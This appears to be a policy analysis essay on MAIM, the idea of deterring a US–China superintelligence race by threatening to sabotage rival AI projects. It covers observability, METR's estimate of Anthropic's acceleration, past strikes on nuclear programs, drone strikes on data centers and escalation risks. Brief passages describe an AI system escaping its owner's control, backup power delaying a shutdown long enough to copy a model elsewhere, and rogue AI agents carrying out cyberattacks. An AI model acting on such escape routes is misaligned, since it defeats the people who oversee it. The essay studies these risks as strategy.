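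| What it has to judge | Whether an attack has happened | What an unfinished AI system will be able to do |

The larger the punishment, the less likely it has to be to deter a state. In the earlier example, a state that stood to gain 3 from racing and lose 1 from sabotage would hold back only if its rival had at least a 75 percent chance of stopping it. If the state stood to lose 300 from a nuclear attack instead, the threshold would be 3 ÷ 303, or about 1 percent. Nuclear deterrence can therefore work even if a state seriously doubts that its rival would retaliate. Because sabotage does so much less harm, MAIM needs a threat that almost always works.

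Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made a similar point in a critical commentary on MAIM. They argued that a state has little to fear from racing, because it ends up without its AI program whether it complies or a rival attacks. In the example, sabotage would therefore leave the state no worse off than holding back. Even with a 95 percent chance of sabotage, racing would be worth 0.05 × 3, or 0.15, while holding back would be worth 0.

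This objection is strongest if compliance means giving up AI altogether. Under MAIM, a complying state could keep its ordinary AI services and the data centers that run them, both of which it might lose in a severe attack. A single spoiled training run would be a much smaller loss.

The RAND authors also doubted that either country could carry out the threat. In Mazarr's summary, they argued that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to bombing a whole industry but a weaker one to a cyberattack on a single project, although the project's owner might be able to move the work elsewhere.

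Timing is another weakness. A state can threaten nuclear retaliation for as long as its weapons survive, but it can no longer sabotage an AI project once that project has given its rival a decisive advantage. Rehman and colleagues concluded that a state could cancel the other side's threat by finishing its project before the attack. They also doubted that intelligence agencies could recognize the right moment to attack, and feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also focuses on how hard it is to see a rival's progress.

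Mazarr later argued that MAIM "inverts" the logic of MAD. During the Cold War, each side kept weapons that could survive a surprise attack, so neither had much to gain from striking first. Under MAIM, states would instead adopt a policy of striking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this description but deny that it counts against MAIM. They call the parallel with MAD a teaching device and point out that MAD has worked even though reality has not fully matched its assumptions. MAIM also has the more modest goal of holding off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They cite American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program as a closer precedent.

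If MAIM works differently from MAD, however, the long nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would keep the peace. The Iranian case is not very reassuring either. The United States used force because threats had not stopped the program, and it was far stronger than Iran.

### What the threat could achieve if a state raced anyway

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that MAIM lacks the reliable response and clear culprit that MAD has, and Delaney makes the same argument. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that neither retaliation nor a known culprit is necessary, because a developer that expects someone to ruin its project has reason to hold back, whoever it is.

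That is correct for the deterrence condition, since m is the chance that the project fails. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use mild sabotage to express growing alarm and to show that they are willing to go further. Anonymous attacks are safer for the attacker, but a victim can't recognize the warning if it doesn't know who sent it or mistakes the sabotage for a software fault.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful against a state determined to build superintelligence whatever its rivals threaten. If rivals threatened to attack the riskiest methods first, such as handing AI research over entirely to AI systems, the state would have a reason to choose safer ones. It would also have to divert money from research to defenses. And if it fortified its data centers and refused all talks, its rivals would know that it was determined to continue and could plan accordingly.

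The first two effects are plausible even if deterrence fails. The last one is less certain, because a state that only wants to protect itself from sabotage would also fortify its data centers. Its rivals could easily misread that as preparation for a bid for dominance.

The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that a state threatening to disrupt that pursuit is defending itself. A government that built superintelligence because it feared its rival would do so first could also claim self-defense.

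### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr proposes a different strategy, called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They would watch each other closely, and the United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, the United States would prepare to withstand attacks and accidents by improving its cybersecurity and disaster recovery plans, and by hiding, dispersing and hardening its AI facilities.

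Mazarr wants to protect data centers so that nobody gains by attacking first. That is nearly the opposite of MAIM, in which Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers to remain vulnerable so that nobody can safely make a bid for dominance. Both proposals can draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers protected the weapons they would retaliate with but left their cities exposed. An advanced data center resembles a city in that a country may depend on its services, but it may also be producing the weapon that a rival fears. If its owner fortified it but still accepted inspections, rivals would have less reason to assume the worst.

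The disagreement comes mostly from different expectations about AI. Mazarr thinks that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will offer total dominance. Scientific discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still need time to make new weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think that fully automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's view. But a doubling is far less than a decade of progress in a year, and the estimate doesn't measure how quickly better AI would become military power.

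In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor resilience. Mueller co-wrote the RAND commentary as well. The two want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop answers to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes. They say their strategy is not meant to win the race or to slow it.

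That leaves a gap if the racing itself endangers everyone. In the two-state illustration where the states took the danger into account, removing sabotage left both better off but raised the risk of catastrophe from 1.5 to 5 percent. Mazarr includes work on keeping AI under control in the resilience program, which would help at home but do less about a reckless project abroad.

### Airstrikes to enforce a ban

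The best-known earlier proposal to use force against AI projects came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a March 2023 article for TIME, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Countries would shut down the largest computing clusters, track the sale of AI chips and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He argued that they should fear a war between nations less than a violation of the ban, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

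Yudkowsky's plan resembles MAIM only in its last resort, which is force. He would have states agree on the rule first and then enforce it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to come before agreement. They doubt that wary governments would build a verification system without a strong reason, and they think the threat could give them one.

The red line would instead be a limit on computing power, which is easier to state than a ban on bids for dominance. The limit would also bind the countries enforcing it, which makes their protective purpose more believable by the rough test of motive suggested earlier. But a country that had never signed the agreement would still face attack for breaking the limit.

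Yudkowsky tolerates war because he believes that superhuman AI, built with anything like current methods, would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who put the chance of that at 5 percent could support the same ban but reject the airstrikes.

Yudkowsky's colleagues Barnett and Scher are more guarded. Only one of the four futures they propose to study is close to MAIM, with countries threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects. They prefer an agreed halt, which would rely on an "off switch", their term for technical and legal means that countries build together.

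### The CNAS report and the headlines about bombing

In late summer 2026, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought the idea of attacking AI projects to a wider public. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, examines how AGI would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. Stokes is skeptical of some of MAIM's assumptions. He argues that a country that built AGI would not automatically dominate its rival, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, which might sometimes be impossible. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

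The report's main recommendations do not include military strikes. The closest is a proposal that officials rehearse a scenario in which China is nearing AGI, to find out when and how Washington might intervene. Another recommendation is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes also recommends talks with China that cover AGI.

Stokes's discussion of more forceful options drew the attention. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, though the same reasoning would apply to China if it fell behind. Stokes also writes that conventional weapons could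 destroy data centers. But according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, he calls this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

At an online event on September 3, a week after the report came out, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start identifying what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared this to how earlier policymakers had learned the science of nuclear weapons and worked out its consequences for policy.

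Some coverage misrepresented a call to study the options as a call to attack. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes the report as suggesting strikes and uses the word "recommendation". Stokes had proposed only planning for an extreme case. Even so, a state would need this kind of planning to make a believable threat, so foreign governments could reasonably pay attention to it.

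### Official positions and the Chinese response

The Chinese news site Guancha's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) accuses an American think tank of proposing strikes on Chinese data centers. It treats the idea as a pretext for attacking civilian infrastructure because of a technology that does not yet exist. It repeats a warning from William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, that such strikes would risk a war between two nuclear powers. Guancha concedes that a think tank does not decide American policy, but argues that discussing strikes so openly makes the atmosphere more hostile.

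Guancha also writes that Beijing's official position is that it wants AI to serve people, insists on human control of military uses, and opposes turning technology into a weapon or a contest between blocs. These principles do not show how China would respond if it believed an American project was about to succeed.

According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), by Tsinghua University's CISS, the American and Chinese leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Stokes adds that they instructed their representatives to set up a channel for it. The dialogue doesn't commit either government to MAIM or to Mazarr's promise of restraint, but both proposals would need such talks. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to keep discussing which developments they would not tolerate, and Mazarr wants them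 to coordinate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

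## Finding a dangerous project and stopping it

Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, wants American agencies to work out what intelligence would justify an attack on a foreign AI project. The answer is fairly concrete for a nuclear program, because a bomb takes a known amount of uranium or plutonium and the plants that make it are unusual, but AI has no such measure. A government that found a dangerous project would also have to stop it for long enough to matter, and past attacks on nuclear programs suggest that this is harder than destroying a building.

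### What a rival can see from outside

A large data center is hard to hide because it needs a big site, a lot of power and many advanced chips. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy, Daley (2026) therefore treats computing resources as the easiest thing to monitor.

Jason Ross Arnold, in his AI Frontiers article on observability, thinks MAIM relies too heavily on these visible signs. A developer can also pull ahead through better algorithms, new model designs or ways of learning more from the same data, none of which a satellite can photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less and needed much less infrastructure than the leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

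Visible signs can also cause false alarms. Arnold imagines American officials noticing that China is stockpiling chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Officials can estimate from the chips how much work a project could do, but not what the work is. A data center where AI systems answer customers' questions looks much the same from outside as one where they design their successors.

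There are also many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on the most advanced models, some spread across several sites, and a few more in Europe. Monitoring rival projects is probably easier for China than for the United States, because American labs have lax security, while the leading Chinese firms are close to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. Chinese firms publish many of their models, but outsiders learn less about what they hold back. If China can see American projects better than the United States can see Chinese ones, the same threat of sabotage will restrain the United States more.

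Under MAIM, each side would tolerate some spying. Arnold points out that a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up, so the victim can't easily tell monitoring from theft. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false reports that understate its progress.

### What it took to see inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of how much access a government would need to recognize automated AI research. METR was trying to answer nearly the same question, with the company's help.

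According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes measures of progress at each main stage of training, the computing power each stage used, test scores of unreleased models, internal studies of how much AI was speeding up the staff, and forecasts for a future model.

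With all this, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before then. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations.

A rival watching from outside would have had far less evidence of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it. So a foreign government that counted Anthropic's chips and measured its electricity use would have found little sign of a change.

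Published information would not have settled the matter either. Mowshowitz notes that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument no longer held once the unreleased models were taken into account. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. By Mowshowitz's account, even specialists had underestimated the speed-up. METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

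Mowshowitz concludes instead that nobody should have been surprised. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same in public, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the document accompanying one of its new models. That is a fair point about 2026, but companies choose whether to publish such figures, and one that thought reporting rapid progress might provoke an attack would probably stop.

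A spy service might steal the data that METR was given, because security at the labs is poor, but it could not ask 15 members of staff what the numbers meant.

Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Halfway through the review, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A rival government would badly want to know that split. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

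Daley traces this old arms control problem to the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have reassured both sides, but they would also have created opportunities for spying. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

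For AI, Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Chips and data centers would keep records that reveal any tampering, and a joint body would check the records against inventories of chips. In principle, chips could use cryptography to prove how much computing a run had used without revealing how the run worked. But Daley expects better AI analysis to help inspectors infer secrets from the records as well as catch cheating. A country that expected to keep its lead would also have little reason to sign, since warning its rival would weaken that lead.

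### No obvious line to cross

Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. In a post quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he writes that this would probably take months, and that a rival could notice and disrupt it.

David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, thinks this line comes too late. By then, a developer with AI that writes ordinary software might be only a short step from, say, a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A foreign government would have to notice that step at once and respond before the developer finished it.

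Abecassis warns of "salami slicing", in which a state advances toward dangerous AI by steps so small that no single one seems to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney give the same warning and contrast the problem with nuclear deterrence, where a launched missile is unmistakable.

METR's figures show how hard it could be to apply a threshold for attacking a rival's project. Suppose a government had decided to attack once AI doubled the pace of a rival's research. METR's best estimate for Anthropic was just under a doubling, with an interval that extended well to either side, and the estimate dropped to 1.4 times the normal pace when it included other companies' models. Even after 11 weeks inside the company, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

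Hendrycks's line, full automation, does better on this test. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". METR could therefore say that Anthropic had not reached the line in October 2026, but by then Anthropic's pace of improvement had already roughly doubled.

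People with good access also disagree about whether a company has crossed thresholds it wrote down in advance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further in November and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. Two suspicious governments can certainly disagree about a threshold if a cooperative company and the evaluator it invited can.

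Abecassis finds that drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make automated research possible rather than at automated research itself, doesn't help much. Developers improve AI broadly rather than one skill at a time, so a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. Developers also can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they often find ways to improve a model after its main training.

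Arnold also disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja about how long a rival would have to react. Arnold worries about a "fast takeoff", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described as lasting minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time for disruption. METR's work took 11 weeks and appeared about a year after the faster progress began. A government that watched continuously could be quicker, but it would still have time to react only if the recursion took months rather than weeks.

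Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers, which a rival can see. Such a limit would stop harmless projects along with dangerous ones, so the world would give up or postpone many of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja don't rule out an earlier line. They write that if automated research proves too late a trigger, the same inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

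That answer depends on getting the inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state can demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because a threat to act when a rival crosses a line gives a state little bargaining power if nobody can monitor the line. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to the dangerous project, but Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented, and it looks a lot like blackmail. It would be less alarming to start with crude limits on things that satellites and trade records can show, then negotiate for more. States would still have to accept many mistakes in the early years, before they had better evidence.

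### Deterrence without a precise line

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that laws often use imprecise words like "reasonable" and still constrain people's behavior.

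They do not think a vague threat will work. In their view, a state that threatened sabotage if its rival reached "AGI" would tell the rival very little. The state would have to clarify an ambiguous line through talks, and through mild sabotage if the talks failed.

The comparison with the power grid supports part of this, since a state that doesn't know exactly where the limit is may well stay far from it. But everyone would know if the grid went down, and the only uncertainty is how the United States would respond. With an AI project, the two sides may disagree about whether anything has happened.

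A government can also refrain from attacking a power grid more easily than it can keep its companies from improving AI. Companies improve their models every few months for ordinary commercial reasons, and if nobody can say which improvement would be too much, a government that wants to comply does not know what to forbid. A judge can later settle what a vague legal term like "reasonable" meant, but here the state that feels threatened would decide for itself whether its rival had gone too far.

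### Missed alarms and false ones

Arnold stresses that a mistake in either direction could be disastrous. A state that misses a real breakthrough could lose its independence, and one that wrongly believes a rival has made a breakthrough could attack a country that has done nothing unusual.

False alarms are likely to be common if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government watches 200 large AI projects and 10 of them are dangerous. Its analysts flag 90 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones. They would then flag 9 dangerous projects and 19 harmless ones, so only about one in three alarms would be correct.

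Requiring stronger evidence reduces false alarms, but it can also lead analysts to miss more dangerous projects. If the analysts demanded so much evidence that they flagged only 1 percent of harmless projects, they would raise about two false alarms. But if they then caught only half of the dangerous projects, they would miss five.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame such mistakes, like the danger of war in general, on the race rather than on MAIM. But misreading a satellite image does harm only if the government had planned to attack.

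### How long attacks delayed nuclear programs

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq never replaced the reactor, so the raid succeeded in that narrow sense.

But Iraq then set out to enrich uranium in secret. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist in the program who later defected, said on CNN in 2003 that it grew from 400 people and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 people and $10 billion afterwards. Hamza's reliability is disputed, but the expansion is well established. International inspectors learned the program's size only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

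Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that the attack turned a drifting weapons effort into a determined one. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, and that Saddam Hussein might have had one by then if the reactor had run. But inspectors and French technicians would have made it hard to divert plutonium unnoticed, so the reactor may never have been the quick route to a bomb that Israel feared.

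Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service at its Natanz enrichment plant around the beginning of 2010, and the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, linked their removal to the Stuxnet computer worm. According to Abecassis, these were about 11 percent of the centrifuges the worm could have affected. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials believed the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Other experts doubted that estimate. Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, pointed out in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown while the worm was supposed to be holding it back.

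The strikes of June 2025 used far more force. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on June 13, and on June 22 the United States struck the plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex near Isfahan. Iran had built Fordow inside a mountain, and the United States attacked it with its heaviest bunker-busting bombs. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

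The attackers also lost track of much of what remained of Iran's nuclear program. Before the strikes, Iran had roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency in early July, and inspectors could no longer verify where the stockpile was. Another war with Iran began less than nine months after the American strikes.

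Israel bombed a suspected reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007, and Syria does not appear to have rebuilt it. But Syria was much weaker than Israel and had relied on North Korean help, whereas Iraq and Iran had their own trained scientists and enough money to try another route. The United States and China have the same advantages in AI.

Based on this record, a state that attacks a capable rival's program can hope to delay it by a few months to a few years, and may never learn how long the delay was. The attack could still be worthwhile, since MAIM is meant only to buy time. But the Iraqi and Iranian cases suggest that the attacker would know less about the program before a second attack than before the first, because the target would have had reason and time to hide it.

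### Why AI projects may recover faster

A nuclear program depends on machines and material that take years to replace, whereas much of an AI project is software and data, which its owner can copy. Abecassis notes that developers monitor a training run closely, so they might notice interference before the run ended. They could then go back to the last good version and continue, losing only some time.

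Abecassis also doubts that an attack on the computing hardware would reach enough of it. Different organizations operate different kinds of machines in different places, and operators who saw the damage spreading could switch off the rest. Conventional weapons would also have trouble reaching enough of the hardware, and an attacker could not pass off a missile strike as an accident.

Abecassis describes two tabletop exercises in which players act out an AI race. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and progress slowed on both sides but continued. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. This is weak evidence, because the players' assumptions determine what happens in such games, but the pattern is easy to reproduce on paper.

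Suppose a project needs 24 months of work and a rival attacks it every six months. Half the attacks succeed, and each success destroys four months of work. The project completes six months of work between attacks and loses an average of two to each attack, so it finishes after about 36 months instead of 24. To stop it for good, the rival would have to destroy work as fast as the project produced it.

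Suppose that AI assistance doubles the project's pace. It would complete a year's worth of work between attacks and still lose only two months' worth, so it would finish in a little over 14 months, compared with 12 without interference. Sabotage that spoils a fixed amount of work therefore matters less as research speeds up, and MAIM's supporters expect research to speed up enormously. Closing a data center for a fixed time is different, because a faster project loses more work in each month of closure.

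Sabotage becomes much harder once training is over. A finished model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and destroying one copy leaves the others intact. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. More sites can therefore run a dangerous model than could have trained it, and those sites are smaller and harder to spot. A state that waits for proof of what a finished model can do might be too late to destroy it.

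Colgan and colleagues found that if an AI system escaped its owner's control inside the United States, American authorities could not cut its power both quickly and legally. One practical difficulty is on-site backup power, which kept data centers running on two recent occasions when they lost their connection to the grid. A foreign attacker would not care about the legal obstacles but would still have to deal with the backup power, and even a few extra hours might be enough to copy a model elsewhere.

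Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to adapt in other ways. A developer could move its training to another site after an attack, divide the work among several sites from the start, or build in places that are hard to strike, such as underground. They also mention advances in algorithms, which don't depend on any particular building.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that these steps would be costly for now, so MAIM could work better in the near future than later. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes AI inspectors, which might help once development needs less computing power or no longer has to be so concentrated, but Arnold objects that they do not yet exist and may arrive too late.

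A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing a rival's model should count as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. The ease of copying a model would then help the saboteur, and theft might reduce the fear of domination. But it would not reduce the fear that the model will escape control, since two countries would be running it instead of one.

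### Data centers hit in the 2026 Iran war

In early March 2026, as the war with Iran began, drones hit several data centers that Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, runs in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from efforts to put out fires (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

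Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in mid-September that the sites were still offline six months later. AWS groups its data centers into regions, each with several separate zones so that a failure in one does not bring down the rest. The strikes damaged more than one zone in Bahrain and effectively took the whole region offline. In the Emirates, AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in one of its three zones.

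Iran may have struck again in the summer. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force announced a cruise missile attack in July. This is Iran's own account, and AWS's September statement dates the disruption from March.

The strikes confirm that data centers are physically fragile, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue. Drones put several out of action for at least half a year, which would be a serious loss to a project short of time. But AWS says most affected customers resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

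These were commercial data centers with many customers, and a leading AI developer would find it harder to move. A bank's records fit on a modest amount of hardware, but a frontier training run may need most of a very large site, and spare capacity on that scale is rare. Justin Copie, whose company is an AWS partner, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity already is. After such an attack, a developer might therefore still have its model and data but have to wait months for somewhere to continue training. It could shorten the wait by reserving a second site, although that would tie up expensive chips.

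AWS is replacing the damaged equipment, but in September it could not say when service would return. Tom's Hardware reports in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* that the Emirates is considering putting data centers underground. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the largest AI sites being too big and producing too much heat to go underground. If the Emirates goes ahead, the project will provide some evidence of how much protection a wealthy state can buy and how long the work takes.

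## Retaliation, escalation and preventive war

Iran's drones hit Amazon's data centers during a war that had already begun. If the United States or China sabotaged the other's AI project in peacetime, a nuclear-armed state would have to decide how to respond. Even a threat of sabotage could start a war if it convinced one side that an attack was coming.

### Misread signals

A move that one government considers harmless can alarm another. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s with an American and a Chinese team. During a dispute at sea between China and the Philippines, the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the area, expecting this to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team thought the carrier was now ideally placed to attack and harder to hit.

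Some steps meant to make MAIM safer could backfire in the same way. If a state built its data centers far from cities, a rival that already suspected it of seeking dominance might conclude that the state was moving its most important project somewhere easier to guard.

The victim may also misjudge how far the attacker means to go. Hackers who break into a data center to spy can often use the same access to do damage later. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so an attack on it may look more serious than the attacker intends. For example, cutting the power to a data center might also black out a nearby military base. And if China fired a conventional missile at a data center on the American mainland, American radar operators could not tell whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

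Leaders may have less time to sort out such confusion than they did in the Cold War. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and might tempt governments to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several countries have given assurances that they won't do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would refrain. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and they think such automation could appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

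### Retaliation for a covert attack

A victim of covert sabotage can avoid a confrontation by blaming a software fault and doing nothing. But if it wants to retaliate, it may target the wrong country.

Suppose a large American training run fails. Officials initially see a 60 percent chance of an ordinary fault, a 30 percent chance of Chinese sabotage and a 10 percent chance of Russian sabotage. Investigators then find proof of sabotage, but nothing that points to either country. The chance that China did it rises to 75 percent. An angry government might consider that enough to retaliate, but there would still be a 25 percent chance that China was innocent. Russia is a serious suspect because, as Delaney notes, it cannot otherwise compete in AI and so may have more reason than China to attack.

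Karl Mueller, one of MAIM's critics at RAND, discusses how to avert attacks on AI projects in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A state can make attacks less likely to succeed, threaten to punish them, or give its rivals other reasons not to attack. Threatening punishment works poorly against cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations because the attacker may hope to go unidentified.

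AI systems that act on their own could make attacks even harder to attribute. In an exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played the American president's senior security advisers responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to establish who or what was responsible to shape the international response. An AI system that escaped control and damaged foreign networks might be mistaken for a government's weapon, at least for the first few days.

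Retaliation can be limited. If China sabotaged an American training run, the United States could sabotage a Chinese one in return, which would slow both projects and might even make the race safer. But if the attacker had no major AI project of its own, the victim would have to attack something else, and the two governments might disagree about what was proportionate.

A public red line becomes more dangerous if the other side has publicly promised to retaliate against any attack. If an American company crossed a Chinese red line by accident, both governments might feel obliged to carry out threats they had hoped never to act on.

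Cyberattacks could also affect whether states go to war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems, so both sides would expect to win. But James Fearon, whose essay appears in the same collection as Mueller's, suggests that commanders who know someone may have tampered with their systems will be less confident that any complicated operation will work, and less inclined to start one.

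### Attacking before the window closes

A state that can disable a rival's project today may be unable to do so next year, once the rival has protected, copied or finished it. This puts the state under pressure to act before it knows whether the project is dangerous.

Suppose a state thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival's project is dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody stops it, the state loses 100. If the state attacks, it expects to lose 30 from retaliation. An attack now has an 80 percent chance of stopping the project. In six months, the state will know whether the project is dangerous, but an attack will be less likely to work. The table shows the state's expected payoff in two cases.

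| | Later attack works 60% of the time | Later attack works 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | −40 | −40 |
| Wait, and attack if the project proves dangerous | −35 | −55 |
| Never attack | −50 | −50 |

If the state will still be able to stop the project fairly easily later, it does best to wait for better evidence. If it is about to lose that chance, it does best to attack at once, even though half of all attacks made on such evidence would hit harmless projects. The rival may have done nothing more threatening in the second case than improve its security.

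MAIM's ban on fortifying data centers is partly meant to avert preventive war. Mazarr's plan to harden them might remove the temptation to attack once the work was complete. But construction could be dangerous, because a rival would know that its chances of a successful attack were shrinking.

### Fear of being attacked first

A state may also launch a preemptive attack because it thinks its rival is about to attack. Unlike a preventive attack, a preemptive attack does not require fear of what the rival might become in later years.

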